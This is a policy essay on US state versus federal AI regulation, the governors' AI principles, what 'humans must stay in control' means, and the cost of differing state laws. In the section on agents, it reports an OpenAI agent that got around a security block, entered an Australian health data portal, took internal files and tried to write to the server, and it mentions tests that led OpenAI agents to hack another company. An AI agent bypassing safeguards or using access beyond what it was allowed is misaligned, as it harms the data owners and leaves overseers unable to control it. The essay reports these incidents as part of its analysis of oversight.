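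Some of the states' demands go well beyond consumer protection as most people understand it. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the suits ask courts to order changes to ChatGPT and award penalties and damages, and that some also seek to restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show they are aligned with human values. Idaho's complaint refers to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". The governors would make Washington responsible for that risk. A state judge applying a law on misleading advertising is also poorly placed to decide when a model is safe enough to improve itself.

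Officials in two of the council's states have already pressed OpenAI on the same subject. In August, according to the Iowa Attorney General's Office, the attorneys general of Indiana and Utah joined a letter about tests that had led OpenAI's agents to hack another company. The letter asked OpenAI to stop the tests until it could run them safely. It had no legal force, but it suggests that state officials will not stay out of AI development while they think nobody in Washington is dealing with it.

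### Hiring tools and notice to workers

Maryland has the only hiring law among the four states. Since October 2020, employers there have needed an applicant's signed consent before using facial recognition to create a template of the applicant's face during a job interview. The statute sets no specific penalty. Consent is also weak protection for someone who needs the job, because they might lose the interview if they refuse.

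Illinois has a broader law. Since January 2026, employers there have had to tell workers and applicants when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal. Employers may not use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, or use ZIP codes as a substitute for race. Workers can complain to the state's human rights department. The ban on discriminatory effects matters more because President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to give low priority to cases based on unequal results without proof of intent. A woman rejected by a biased hiring tool may therefore have a better chance with a state complaint than a federal one.

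New York City's experience shows that a hiring rule can have little effect if employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. Since July 2023, employers in the city that use certain automated hiring tools have had to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. Researchers who checked 391 employers early in 2024 found published audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such a tool, and some may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs because a human manager was involved. An outsider cannot tell which, so the city would have to investigate.

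Notice rules for layoffs inform officials as well as workers. Connecticut requires employers to disclose whether AI was a reason for a mass layoff, and the state could use the answers to identify which industries need retraining money. The rule will work only if employers answer honestly, and a company may not want to admit that it replaced people with software. Indiana's legislature considered limits on automated employment decisions in 2026, but the bill died in committee.

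### Moore's call for a worker's voice

In the press release that accompanied the principles, Moore said governors would make sure that "workers have a voice in deployment of new technology". The six principles, as Stanciuc reports them, instead include a promise to help workers facing disruption. That help would come after an employer has changed the work, too late to give workers a voice in the change.

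Moore did not say how much say workers should have. Suppose a hospital plans to let AI schedule its nurses' shifts. A weak rule would require the hospital to tell the nurses a month in advance. A stronger one would require it to consult them and answer their objections, for instance that the software ignores school hours. The strongest would require it to negotiate with the nurses' union before using the system.

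States have much less power over that last option than Moore's remark might suggest. Federal labour law governs collective bargaining in most private companies and overrides state rules on it. If private-sector workers have a union, federal law may already require their employer to bargain over technology that changes their working conditions. A state could probably still require employers to give notice, since it can set other minimum employment standards.

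Governors have more control over their own workforces, which federal bargaining law does not cover. Moore could require Maryland's agencies to consult staff before introducing AI. But North Carolina law bars public employers from making collective agreements with unions, so Stein could offer consultation but not a union contract. Notice and consultation are probably the most that all four governors could support. Braun's statement in the press release was about making the workforce "AI-ready", which is closer to training than to bargaining.

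### The NGA's work on jobs

The NGA has two projects on workers and AI, and by the end of November 2026 neither had produced much that a displaced worker could use.

The first is the working group that the NGA launched in January with the Center for Civic Futures and the consulting firm McKinsey. It includes governors' advisers from more than 20 states, according to the NGA's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026). *NGA Launches Working Group on AI & the Future of Work* says the group's roadmap will describe the technology, survey state and federal policy, suggest principles for governors, and cover AI in state government. The roadmap was due in November and was to be presented at a meeting in December, but it does not seem to have come out on time. The delay matters a little because many new governors take office in January and will soon be preparing budgets.

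The National Governors Association's *AI and the Future of Work Roundtable* lists measures that states are already trying, such as dashboards that track which occupations AI is likely to affect and scholarships for quick retraining. The advisers also raised the hard question of whether unemployment trust funds, which states use to pay benefits, are the right way to support displaced workers. States can lengthen these benefits without passing any law about AI. In North Carolina, benefits can last as little as 12 weeks when unemployment is low, so someone who lost an office job and began a one-year course would run out of benefits less than a quarter of the way through.

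At the roundtable, McKinsey told the advisers that today's technology could in theory automate more than half of US work hours, but that AI would change jobs rather than eliminate them in large numbers. The second claim does not follow from the first. If software can do half the work of a team of ten, the employer can keep all ten and produce twice as much, or keep five and produce the same amount. The outcome depends on whether customers want more of what the team makes. States that plan only for retraining are assuming that most jobs will change rather than disappear.

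The second project is a $1 million partnership with RAISE US, an organisation led by Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, Braun's predecessor as governor of Indiana. The National Governors Association's *NGA, RAISE US Announce $1 Million Partnership to Promote States’ Efforts* says the partnership will look for ways to encourage companies to retrain and redeploy workers, support people between jobs, and link training to what employers need. RAISE US already works with Maryland, Utah, Arkansas and Connecticut on apprenticeships and short courses. The partners will present their findings at the NGA's meeting on 18–20 February 2027. The money comes to about $18,000 for each of the NGA's 55 members, which is enough to share ideas but far too little to retrain workers on a large scale.

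*New American Opportunity Project to Address Debt, AI-Driven Economic Disruption* (Peck, 2026) describes a larger, longer-term joint project with the Bipartisan Policy Center to develop ideas on public debt, the social safety net and economic disruption from AI, and to promote them before the 2028 election cycle. If AI displaces many workers before then, governors will have to rely mainly on the programmes they already have.

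### What each federal proposal would leave standing

The main federal proposals would treat these protections very differently:

- The 2025 moratorium would have blocked Utah's chatbot rules and probably the Illinois notice rule, but left general consumer and discrimination law in force.
- The December 2025 order leaves every state protection standing unless a court blocks it.
- The White House framework would preserve general consumer and discrimination law, but put AI-specific rules on chatbots, prices and hiring at risk if they unduly burden lawful uses of AI.
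- The June draft of the Great American AI Act would preserve nearly all of these protections, because they either regulate the use of AI or apply generally.
- The FRONTIER Act would preserve consumer and child protection expressly, and hiring rules would probably survive because they lie outside the subjects it preempts.
- The voluntary accord displaces no state law.

The suits against OpenAI are harder to classify because each combines several claims. The White House framework would limit states' ability to penalise developers for what others do. That could defeat a claim that ChatGPT helped a user plan an attack, but leave intact a claim that OpenAI lied about its safety testing. Under the June draft, the exemption for general laws would protect the suits as a whole, but OpenAI could still argue that an order restricting self-improving models conflicted with the new federal safety rules.

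If Utah passed Fiefia's stalled bill on safety plans in 2027 and Congress then enacted the FRONTIER Act, the bill's two halves would also fare differently. The half on plans for protecting children would have a good chance of surviving, while federal law would probably displace the half on plans for catastrophic risks to the public. That is close to the division Cox argued for in February.

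## What "humans must stay in control" commits anyone to

The most widely repeated line from the governors' announcement is Governor Moore's statement in the National Governors Association's press release: "We agree that humans must stay in control." None of the six principles, as Stanciuc's article reports them, mentions human control, though a reader could easily take the phrase for one of them because the article's title puts it next to the words "US governors set AI principles". The proposal comes closest when it calls for independent reviews and incident reports, which would help people find out that a model was out of control but would not give anyone the power to stop it.

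The phrase therefore commits Moore more than it commits the council. What it commits him to depends on which humans he means and what they are supposed to control.

### Three things the phrase could mean

| Meaning | Who has control | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Review of decisions | A person who can overturn an automated decision about someone | Does the reviewer overturn wrong decisions before they do lasting harm? |
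| Control of a system | The organisation that runs the system | Can it notice a fault, stop the system and correct it before the harm becomes serious? |
| Public control of development | Society, through its government | Can elected officials make a company delay or change a model against its wishes? |

A system can pass one test and fail another. A bank can monitor, adjust and switch off its card fraud filter, so it controls the system. But nobody reviews a blocked payment until the customer phones, which is probably too late to complete the purchase. A benefits office can have the opposite problem. Its caseworkers may read every file and overturn bad refusals, but if the software supplier changes the model, the office can't detect the change or go back to the old version.

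Public control is separate from both review and a company's control of its own models. A legislature that votes after open debate for automatic speeding fines with no appeal has exercised public control but abolished review. A company might have excellent control of its models in a country whose government has no legal power to slow it down.

Mark Kennedy, in notes for the federal AI Action Plan, wants a human "in the loop" for autonomous weapons and medical AI, meaning that a person makes the decision. For self-driving cars and AI-assisted finance, he would accept a human "on the loop", who lets the system run and can intervene. These terms describe a person's place in the process, but someone in either role can still miss every error if they are badly placed or badly informed.

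Moore's remarks support two readings. In the press release, he turned next to protecting workers, consumers and children, which suggests review of decisions that affect them. In an interview published three days later, he said that voters hate AI because they fear losing control, that God gave dominion "to humanity, not to robots", and that the issue is "man versus machine", according to Curi. Those comments sound much more like public control of AI development.

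### A reviewer with twelve seconds per decision

Suppose a reviewer at a health insurer handles 300 AI decisions an hour, or one every 12 seconds. If the AI is wrong 2 percent of the time, the reviewer sees six wrong decisions an hour. Someone who approved everything without reading it would still be right 98 percent of the time, so an insurer that measured only overall accuracy could hardly tell this person from a careful colleague. To tell them apart, the insurer would have to add decisions it knew were wrong to the queue and count how many each reviewer overturned.

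Real reviewers have worked faster than this. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or 3,000 an hour. The software they used was simpler than current AI. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete.

More time helps, but perhaps less than one would hope. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists a set of mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists classified about 80 percent of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced group got about 20 percent right and the most experienced about 45 percent. In a 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with training in AI, about 12 minutes for each written case. Doctors who received advice with deliberate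 errors in half the cases scored 73 percent, while those who received advice without errors scored 85 percent.

Both experiments gave the doctors far more errors to catch than a good AI system would make. I expect that helped them, if anything, because people who rarely see a mistake tend to stop looking for one.

Human review can also work well. In a Swedish screening trial with more than 100,000 women, AI scored each mammogram for risk, and radiologists read the riskiest scans twice and the rest once, instead of reading every scan twice. They found 29 percent more cancers than radiologists using the standard method, with 44 percent less reading. The radiologists still made the decisions, and the scores helped them focus on the riskiest scans.

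The insurer could do something similar. If a proper check takes three minutes, checking all 300 decisions an hour would require 15 reviewers. If a tenth of the decisions are denials and the insurer checks only those, it needs one and a half. Nobody would then catch wrong approvals, but these mostly cost the insurer money, while a wrong denial can leave a patient without treatment.

One incident from 2026 supports both sides. *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (陈, 2026), a text from China's state broadcaster, cites a September CNN report that US forces had prepared to board a merchant ship because an intelligence report wrongly said it was carrying nuclear material. Just before they acted, an officer checked the intelligence report and found that an analyst had written it with a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. The officer's review caught the error, but the analyst, who was also human, had already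 let it through.

### Agents that act faster than anyone can check

Nobody can approve each step of an AI agent that takes several steps a second, so people have to control it by setting limits beforehand and by being able to stop it and repair any damage.

Suppose an agent starts deleting customer records by mistake, at 50 a second. An alarm sounds after 20 seconds, and an engineer needs another 40 to shut the agent down, after it has deleted 3,000 records. If the company keeps good backups, it can restore the records and passes the test. If the agent were instead sending the records to an outside server, a minute would be too long, because nobody can recall data that strangers have copied. The company could then pass only by denying the agent access to the records or to the internet, or by making large transfers wait for a person's approval.

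Stock markets already work partly in this way. Computers trade far faster than people can follow, and US exchanges automatically halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent before mid-afternoon. The halt gives people time to think without anyone having to be quick enough to order it.

A stop button is also useless if nobody knows there is a reason to press it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent collecting Australian medical data met a security block and found a way around it. It entered a data portal of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. 陈 reports that OpenAI noticed only during a review in August and emailed the Australian authorities on 10 September. OpenAI could presumably have stopped the agent in seconds, but it took about two months to learn that it should have, so by the test in the table it did not control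 the agent.

Companies can use a second AI to watch the first, and at these speeds they will often have to. The people in charge then depend on the monitor, so they need to test it with planted misbehaviour, as the insurer tests its reviewers.

### Who could enforce each meaning

Under the governors' proposal, states would enforce most human review of AI decisions, since it concerns how insurers, employers and public agencies use AI. Since October 2025, Maryland law has barred health insurers from letting software deny care on its own. Insurers can easily comply with such laws on paper if a doctor can confirm a denial every few seconds, so states should also check how many wrong denials the doctors catch.

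Even here, the states' authority is limited. Maryland cannot tell a federal agency how to review its decisions on disability benefits. Federal law also exempts health plans that employers fund themselves from most state insurance rules, and these plans cover most workers who get insurance through their jobs.

Both the states and Washington would regulate human control of AI systems. A state could require a hospital to show that it can shut down an agent that schedules operations, while Washington would set the rules for agents that a developer is still testing. If the agent in Australia was a finished product, it would fall under neither, because the division doesn't assign responsibility for international harm from use.

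Washington would hold almost all public control over AI development. This is awkward for Moore, because his interview best fits this meaning of "control", and the division gives governors less power here than under any other meaning. They could lobby Congress, but if Congress did nothing, the companies would go on deciding. California's proposed power to shut down dangerous models would give a state some of that control.

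"Humans must stay in control" also leaves open which humans. In September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made commitments about a proposed slowdown in AI development, which experts assess in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). If these executives set the pace, humans are in control but the public is not, and "man versus machine" is a poor description of that dispute between people. Csernatoni's *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* (2026) argues that the companies retain considerable power to define the risks of their systems and the terms on which others examine them. Moore seems to share this worry, since he complained in the same interview about the influence of "such a small group of companies".

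### The American and Chinese statements

Three days before the governors published their principles, President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Xi called on the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to China's foreign ministry, whose account describes no specific safety mechanism. Similar wording came from the leaders' previous meeting in September and appears in the title of Stan (2026), *‘Always under human control’*. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) compares the ministry's account with the remarks of Trump, who opposed any global regulation that might control or stifle the technology.

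Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the American version of the military AI agreement on television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and later that "no major military operation" should begin without a human. A warship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles would break the first commitment but probably not the second. "Involved" is also vague, because it could cover the sailor who switched the gun on that morning.

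The headline of *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) and its summary of the talks suggest that neither government has explained how the pledge will work.

In November 2024, Xi and President Biden made a narrower and better commitment when they affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Officials on both sides know what it covers because it applies to only one decision, although neither country can easily check whether the other is keeping to it. The channel for reporting AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 is more practical still, because either government can test it by sending a message.

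Moore's phrase is about as broad as Xi's and much broader than Bessent's. To turn any of them into a rule, someone would have to write down who must do what, what happens if they fail, and how an outsider could check. This is possible even for the most advanced models. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain the development and deployment of these models in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

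For the health insurer, a rule might require a doctor to review every denial and the insurer to plant 200 wrong denials in the queue each quarter. If the doctors overturned fewer than 180 of them, the insurer would have to stop using the software until the doctors did better. People could disagree about the numbers, but they would be arguing about a specific requirement.

### Whether a broad phrase helps

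There is a decent case for keeping the phrase vague at first. Two Republicans and two Democrats had about seven weeks to agree on a position, and a fight over shutdown powers could have prevented any agreement. Voters can also hold a governor to a public commitment. If Moore later opposed a bill requiring human review of benefit refusals, his opponents would quote him. Diplomats can use a shared phrase as a starting point for talks about particular weapons or uses. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, by an American and a Chinese author, discusses steps the two countries could take.

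The case against the phrase "humans must stay in control" is that people who disagree about nearly everything in AI policy can all accept it. Bessent endorsed human involvement in military decisions while his president was rejecting global rules. A supporter of the 2025 moratorium and a supporter of California's proposed ban on self-improving AI could both use the phrase, the first meaning control by engineers at AI companies and the second meaning control by the legislature. A member of Congress could not use their agreement to decide how to vote on either measure.

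The phrase probably did more good than harm in November, when the governors mainly needed to show that both parties wanted some oversight. It will be less useful in January, once there are bills to vote on. All four governors could probably support having a doctor review insurance denials. They might well disagree about whether an official should be able to stop a company from training a model, and Moore's sentence let them announce their agreement without finding out whether they disagreed about that.

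## The argument that differing state laws are too costly

The main objection to the governors' plan is that companies would still have to follow different AI rules in different states. People who make this objection usually rely on four premises:

- States are passing many AI laws that differ from one another.
- Complying with all of them is expensive, above all for small companies.
- The expense slows American AI and helps China.
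- Only federal preemption can solve the problem.

President Trump's December 2025 order called for one national standard, "not 50 discordant State ones". *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, quotes that line with approval. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer (2025), a senior fellow at R Street, told a House subcommittee that small developers struggle most with compliance and that confusing state rules would handicap the country just as its race with China begins.

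Representatives Obernolte and Trahan made a different point in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). "Protections that depend on your zip code are not enough," they wrote, because people in most states have no frontier safety law. That is a good reason for a federal law, but a federal floor would protect those people as well as a ceiling would.

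Some Democratic governors also worry about differing state laws. Thierer quotes Ned Lamont of Connecticut on "a patchwork quilt of regulations" and Kathy Hochul of New York, who doubted in September 2025 that differing state rules would inspire innovation. Hochul still signed New York's law on frontier models three months later, when Congress had not acted.

### Bills, laws and duties on companies

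Opponents of state laws usually cite the number of bills. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 1,208 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as in 2024, but states enacted only 144 of them. Of those laws, 67 restrict deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, sound or video of real people. Another 27 impose no requirements (some only set up a study group), and 22 bind only public bodies. The remaining 28 laws, about one for every 43 bills, put duties on private companies that develop or deploy AI.

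Most of the 28 laws are narrow. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) reviewed the 26 that states had passed by late November and classed only five as broad. One of the others bars software in Oregon from using the title "nurse". Another requires food delivery apps in California to let customers reach a human. Few companies would have to comply with more than a handful of these laws.

Bill counts are also a poor guide to which states regulate most. Thierer warned that New York was considering over 130 AI measures, but *More than 1000 AI bills later*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, found that the state passed relatively few of the 76 bills it considered on the five most common topics. Texas considered 41 bills on those topics and enacted more than a quarter of them.

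Legislators in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 AI bills in 2026, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), an article by Engine, a group that speaks for start-ups. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counts 109 new AI laws in 29 states by 1 July, compared with 121 in 39 states by the same date in 2025. He counts 159 for all of 2025 and MultiState counts 144, so these figures depend on what the counter calls an AI law.

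There may be more laws that bind companies than in 2025, though Brennen does not count them separately. He counts 14 laws on companion chatbots and at least six on health insurers' use of AI, for a total of at least 20, and California passed more chatbot laws later in the year. So the overall number of laws seems to be levelling off, while the number that bind companies is probably still rising.

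The differences between the laws matter as much as their number. According to Brennen, most of the 14 chatbot laws build on those California and New York passed in 2025, requiring warnings that the chatbot is not human and safeguards against self-harm. They differ on age checks and parental oversight, where Republican-backed bills tend to be stricter. A company can handle some differences, such as how often a chatbot must remind children that it is not human, by following the strictest rule everywhere.

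Differing definitions are more of a nuisance. Thierer points out that states could have dozens of meanings for terms such as "high risk" AI, so a company would have to work out state by state whether the law covers its product. Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, makes the same complaint for the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group. This is a real cost, even for companies that turn out to be exempt.

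### What compliance costs

There are several estimates of the cost. Crenshaw and Richards (2025) published one for the US Chamber of Commerce, and ACT | The App Association (2025), a trade group for software developers, used a European estimate. *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S* (Rinehart 2025) examines California's official figures, and AEI published an estimate for a California bill. *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* (Castro, Dascoli and Diebold 2022), written for the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, estimates the cost of privacy laws rather than AI laws.

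| Estimate | What it prices | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 92,000 fewer US jobs, or up to 713,000 | Colorado's 2024 AI law, applied nationwide | The Chamber scaled up a study of Colorado with an economic model |
| $6,768 per business in the first year | California's rule on privacy risk assessments | Economists working for the state multiplied 120 hours by $56.40 an hour |
| 17 percent of the cost of building a regulated AI system | European rules | An EU-funded study |
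| $2 million to $6 million per company over ten years | A California bill on automated decisions | Four language models gave their estimates |
| $98 billion to $112 billion a year | The costs that 50 state privacy laws would impose on businesses in other states | The think tank built its own economic model |

Most of these figures reflect the cost of strict regulation, not the added cost of laws that differ between states. A company pays both to comply with a rule and to keep track of how it varies from state to state. An equally strict federal rule would save it only the second cost. The Chamber's figure assumes that Colorado's law is in force everywhere, which would be a uniform national rule, and the European figure comes from rules meant to be the same in every EU country.

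Another problem with the Chamber's projection is that it depends heavily on the model used. The Chamber started from a Common Sense Institute study, which projects that the law would leave Colorado with 40,000 fewer jobs. Colorado has about 2 percent of the country's jobs, so simple scaling would give a national loss of about 2 million, far above either of the Chamber's figures. The Chamber may have had good reasons for the difference. Colorado has also replaced the law since then.

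California's estimate is more transparent, but Rinehart shows how much it depends on the assumed hourly rate and number of hours. If a business hires consultants at $148 an hour, the same 120 hours cost $17,760. He also asked three language models to act as a compliance officer, and two of them estimated 400 to 580 hours, according to the version of his article that AEI published. At the official wage, 580 hours would cost $32,712, nearly five times the state's figure. Rinehart calls all such estimates "heroic". A language model's guess is especially weak evidence, since it isn't based on any experience of compliance. But he is right that official figures are often wrong too. Federal auditors found one paperwork estimate that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

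The best evidence on small companies is a survey reported by Crenshaw and Richards. In it, 65 percent of small businesses said they worry about the cost of conflicting state and local rules, and a third said they would cut back on AI if they had to comply with laws like Colorado's and California's. Owners may not actually do what they tell a business lobby they would, but fixed costs fall hardest on small companies, so it is plausible that such laws would lead them to use less AI.

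The Chamber's most quotable figure, that California's new rules cost a small business nearly $16,000 a year, is weaker. The Chamber gives the hypothetical example of a local coffee shop owner who thinks twice about using AI to expand across state lines. But the figure covers privacy and cybersecurity duties as well as rules on algorithms. California's privacy law also generally applies only to businesses with more than about $26 million in revenue or a substantial trade in personal data, which excludes nearly every coffee shop.

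Only the privacy estimate tries to measure what state laws cost businesses elsewhere. According to MediaPost's *Privacy Pastiche*, the estimate attributes $78 billion a year to California's law alone, including $32 billion outside the state. The total, more than $1 trillion over ten years, assumes that all 50 states pass laws. Four years after the estimate, only 20 had done so, and Crenshaw (2026) writes that most of them followed a model first used in Virginia, while California and Maryland were stricter. A forecast for 50 separate laws is a poor guide to the cost of 20 mostly similar ones, and an even poorer guide to the cost of AI laws.

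The second premise is therefore partly right. State AI laws cost companies money and burden small companies most, but nobody has produced a good estimate of what the differences between the laws cost. A survey could produce a better estimate by asking companies how much less they would spend if every state had California's exact rules.

### Whether the cost slows American AI

There is even less evidence for the link to China. Thierer, R Street and the Chamber name no American AI model that a state law delayed. The Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI*, an opinion article against state rules, says that private investment in AI in the United States is still about ten times China's. That lead is hard to reconcile with serious damage from state laws so far, although investment might have been even higher without them.

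CCIA estimates that preemption would bring the federal government $561 billion in extra revenue, assuming that AI will greatly increase economic growth. That assumption may well be correct, but the estimate also requires evidence that state laws would hold back a large part of the growth, which a forecast of AI's benefits does not provide.

State laws occasionally keep a product off the market. In 2018 Google released a feature that matched people's selfies with faces in paintings but withheld it from users in Illinois and Texas, apparently because of those states' laws on biometric data. People elsewhere could still use it. Federal export controls had a broader effect in June 2026, when they led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from the public everywhere.

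The Examiner article also cites the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. Janssen and colleagues found in 2022 that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect and that new app launches fell by half. This is the strongest evidence that rules can deter small developers. But the regulation is a single law for the whole EU, so the finding is evidence about the risks of strict rules, including strict federal ones, rather than differing ones.

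The Fortune commentary *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) argues that Chinese companies benefit from a unified national framework, though it admits that Beijing's regulation is hardly light. Wu's comparison of the two countries found fragmented regulation in both. Even if the commentary is right about China, its argument would matter only if state laws were slowing American companies enough to offset their lead in investment.

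Researchers could get better evidence by comparing AI start-ups in Colorado with similar ones in neighbouring states after 2024, or by counting the AI products that companies offer in some states and withhold from others. Until someone does this, the claim about China is a guess, though a reasonable one if states start passing much broader laws.

### Remedies short of preemption

Even preemption would remove only part of the patchwork of state laws. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would block laws specifically on developing models, but few of the 28 laws from 2025 fit that description. R Street expects many state policies to remain under a federal framework. Congress could preempt the remaining laws too, but it would then have to replace their protections or justify to parents its decision not to.

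States already reduce the differences between their laws by copying one another. CCIA's own guide for its members, *State Landscape Artificial Intelligence* (2025), says legislators "often borrow or mimic" ideas from other states. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois are the best example, and GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) suggests their overlap was deliberate. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that also includes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

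If states copy one another's AI laws, companies can save nearly as much as they would under federal preemption. Suppose it costs a company $100,000 to comply with a new chatbot law but only $10,000 to check that a near copy requires nothing more. (Both figures are invented.) Fourteen unrelated laws would cost $1.4 million, one original and 13 copies would cost $230,000, and a single federal law would cost $100,000. Copying would achieve 90 percent of the saving from a federal law. But legislators tend to change what they copy, and one new clause on age checks can turn a $10,000 review into another $100,000 project.

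Model laws are supposed to keep state laws from differing. The Uniform Law Commission, a body of state-appointed lawyers, drafts statutes for states to adopt word for word. Its greatest success, the Uniform Commercial Code, governs sales and other business transactions. Nearly every state adopted it, but this took about 15 years. The commission's privacy act was less successful. IAPP's *Projected $1T compliance costs for state privacy law patchwork* reported in 2022 that Nebraska was the first state to introduce the act, yet most states ended up following Virginia's law. Legislators apparently preferred a law that another state had already passed to one drafted by experts.

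An interstate compact would bind states more tightly, because it is a contract between them. Insurers can already file a new life insurance policy with one joint commission instead of with each of more than 40 member states. An AI compact could likewise let companies file audits and incident reports once. But every member's legislature would have to pass the same text and any later amendment, a serious drawback for a technology that changes this quickly. Some compacts also need Congress's consent.

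A federal floor could help if Congress set it high enough that most states saw no reason to go further. Doug Robinson, who heads NASCIO, the association of state technology chiefs, said he would prefer a floor that states could build on, according to Route Fifty's *AI preemption ‘top of mind’ for state, local tech leaders*. A low floor would do little because states that want strict rules would still write their own.

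Thierer himself suggests a useful partial solution for subjects that Congress leaves to the states. He wants a federal working group to develop common definitions and standards, for example on child safety. States could then use the same definition of a companion chatbot but set different requirements for it. This would resolve many of the problems caused by differing definitions without taking power from any state.

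These alternatives weaken the claim that only preemption can solve the problem, but they are slower and less certain than a federal ceiling. States took years to adopt the Uniform Commercial Code, and a company that needs an answer next year cannot wait that long.

### The governors' reply

The governors do not deny that inconsistent rules are a problem, and the National Governors Association lists more consistent state frameworks among its aims. They argue that states can reduce much of the inconsistency themselves.

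So far that is an aspiration, with no reported model bill, compact or deadline. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2025) reports that attorneys general from both parties set up a national task force with major AI developers, but the task force deals with emerging risks and has no power to make state laws match.

The four leaders, two Republican and two Democratic governors, could easily give a better demonstration that states can coordinate. Their states all still lack laws on companion chatbots, and could enact them in 2027 with the same definitions and age limits. If they enacted four different laws instead, Thierer could cite those laws as further evidence for the argument in his testimony.

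Counting the different definitions of a companion chatbot in state law each year could show whether coordination is working nationally. Suppose 14 laws today use five definitions. Coordination would be working if 28 laws in 2028 still used five, but not if they used 15.

### States as laboratories

Defenders of state laws also argue that differences between them let the country find out which rules work. In the StateScoop article *Congress must preserve state authority in AI governance*, computing experts Larry Medsker and Jeremy Epstein cite Justice Louis Brandeis's 1932 description of states as laboratories. They say many states are already testing different mixes of transparency and accountability rules, and that a freeze on state law would leave agencies without safeguards of their own.

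State laws are useful as experiments only if someone measures the results. Colorado's record on this is disappointing. The state passed the country's first broad law on algorithmic discrimination in 2024, postponed it, then replaced it in 2026, apparently before its main duties had ever applied. New Mexico rejected a similar bill, and Virginia's governor vetoed one. Other states may have been wise not to follow Colorado, but they could learn only from the lobbying and the drafting problems, because the law had no effects on workers or employers to observe. New York City's law on hiring audits was more informative because it took effect and researchers checked who had complied. Their findings exposed a flaw that other legislatures can avoid.

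Chatbot laws could provide a better experiment, since some states require strong age checks and others do not. Researchers could compare how many children get past the checks, how many adults the checks wrongly block, and how often chatbots still give minors harmful replies. Texas takes a more deliberate approach by letting companies test AI systems for up to 36 months with less exposure to regulation, according to Center Forward's *Navigating a National Patchwork* (2026). If Texas published what went wrong in those tests, other states could use the results.

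The argument that states learn from each other's experiments would be proved right if a legislature adopted or dropped a rule because of measured results in another state. There is little sign of that yet. In 2026, states were copying California's chatbot law within months of its taking effect, before anyone could know whether it protected children.

The governors want state laws to be consistent and also want to learn from them, but haste helps consistency and makes learning harder. These aims conflict less if states agree on definitions and reporting formats but impose different duties. Companies would then know which laws covered them, and researchers could compare states using the same kinds of data.

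### When one large state sets the rule

Brandeis thought a state could try experiments "without risk to the rest of the country". Thierer replies that this fails when one or two large states in effect set the rules for everyone. A company that cannot afford to leave California may find it cheaper to follow California's rules everywhere than to build a separate product. People in Texas then live under a law they had no vote on. Thierer also cites Dan Burk, a law professor who argued in 1997, writing about the internet, that if every company follows the strictest state, no other state can try a lighter rule.

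This argument has some merit. The law firm Latham & Watkins titled a client briefing *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), and the GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025), written for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault and Ramaswamy complain that state bills impose costs far beyond the state's borders.

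But the worry that California will set rules for the whole country is in tension with the patchwork argument. If companies follow California's rules everywhere, they face one set of rules instead of 50, and the objection is then that those rules are too strict or that the wrong people wrote them. Both problems can exist at once for different products. One state's law on training frontier models can in effect bind the whole country. Hiring tools and chatbot account pages are easier to adapt to each state, so laws on them are more likely to produce a patchwork than to let California set the rules nationwide.

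California is also less extreme on AI than its critics suggest. It has a large AI industry to lose, and Newsom has vetoed several AI bills, including one that he said could effectively bar minors from using chatbots. New York and Illinois chose to follow California's frontier law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls the transparency that all three laws require "the right starting point". If California did pass an extreme law, Congress could override that law without overriding every state's.

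None of this answers the complaint about voting. Texans can't vote for California's legislators, but they are represented in Congress, where California holds 52 of the 435 House seats. That is a strong reason for Congress to set the rules on training frontier models, and the governors' proposal would mostly give it that job. Thierer also favours dividing authority between development and use. Unlike the governors, he would stop states from adding to the federal rules on frontier models or requiring their own bias audits, even if Congress's rules turned out to be weak.

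## The objection that governors do not understand AI well enough to regulate it

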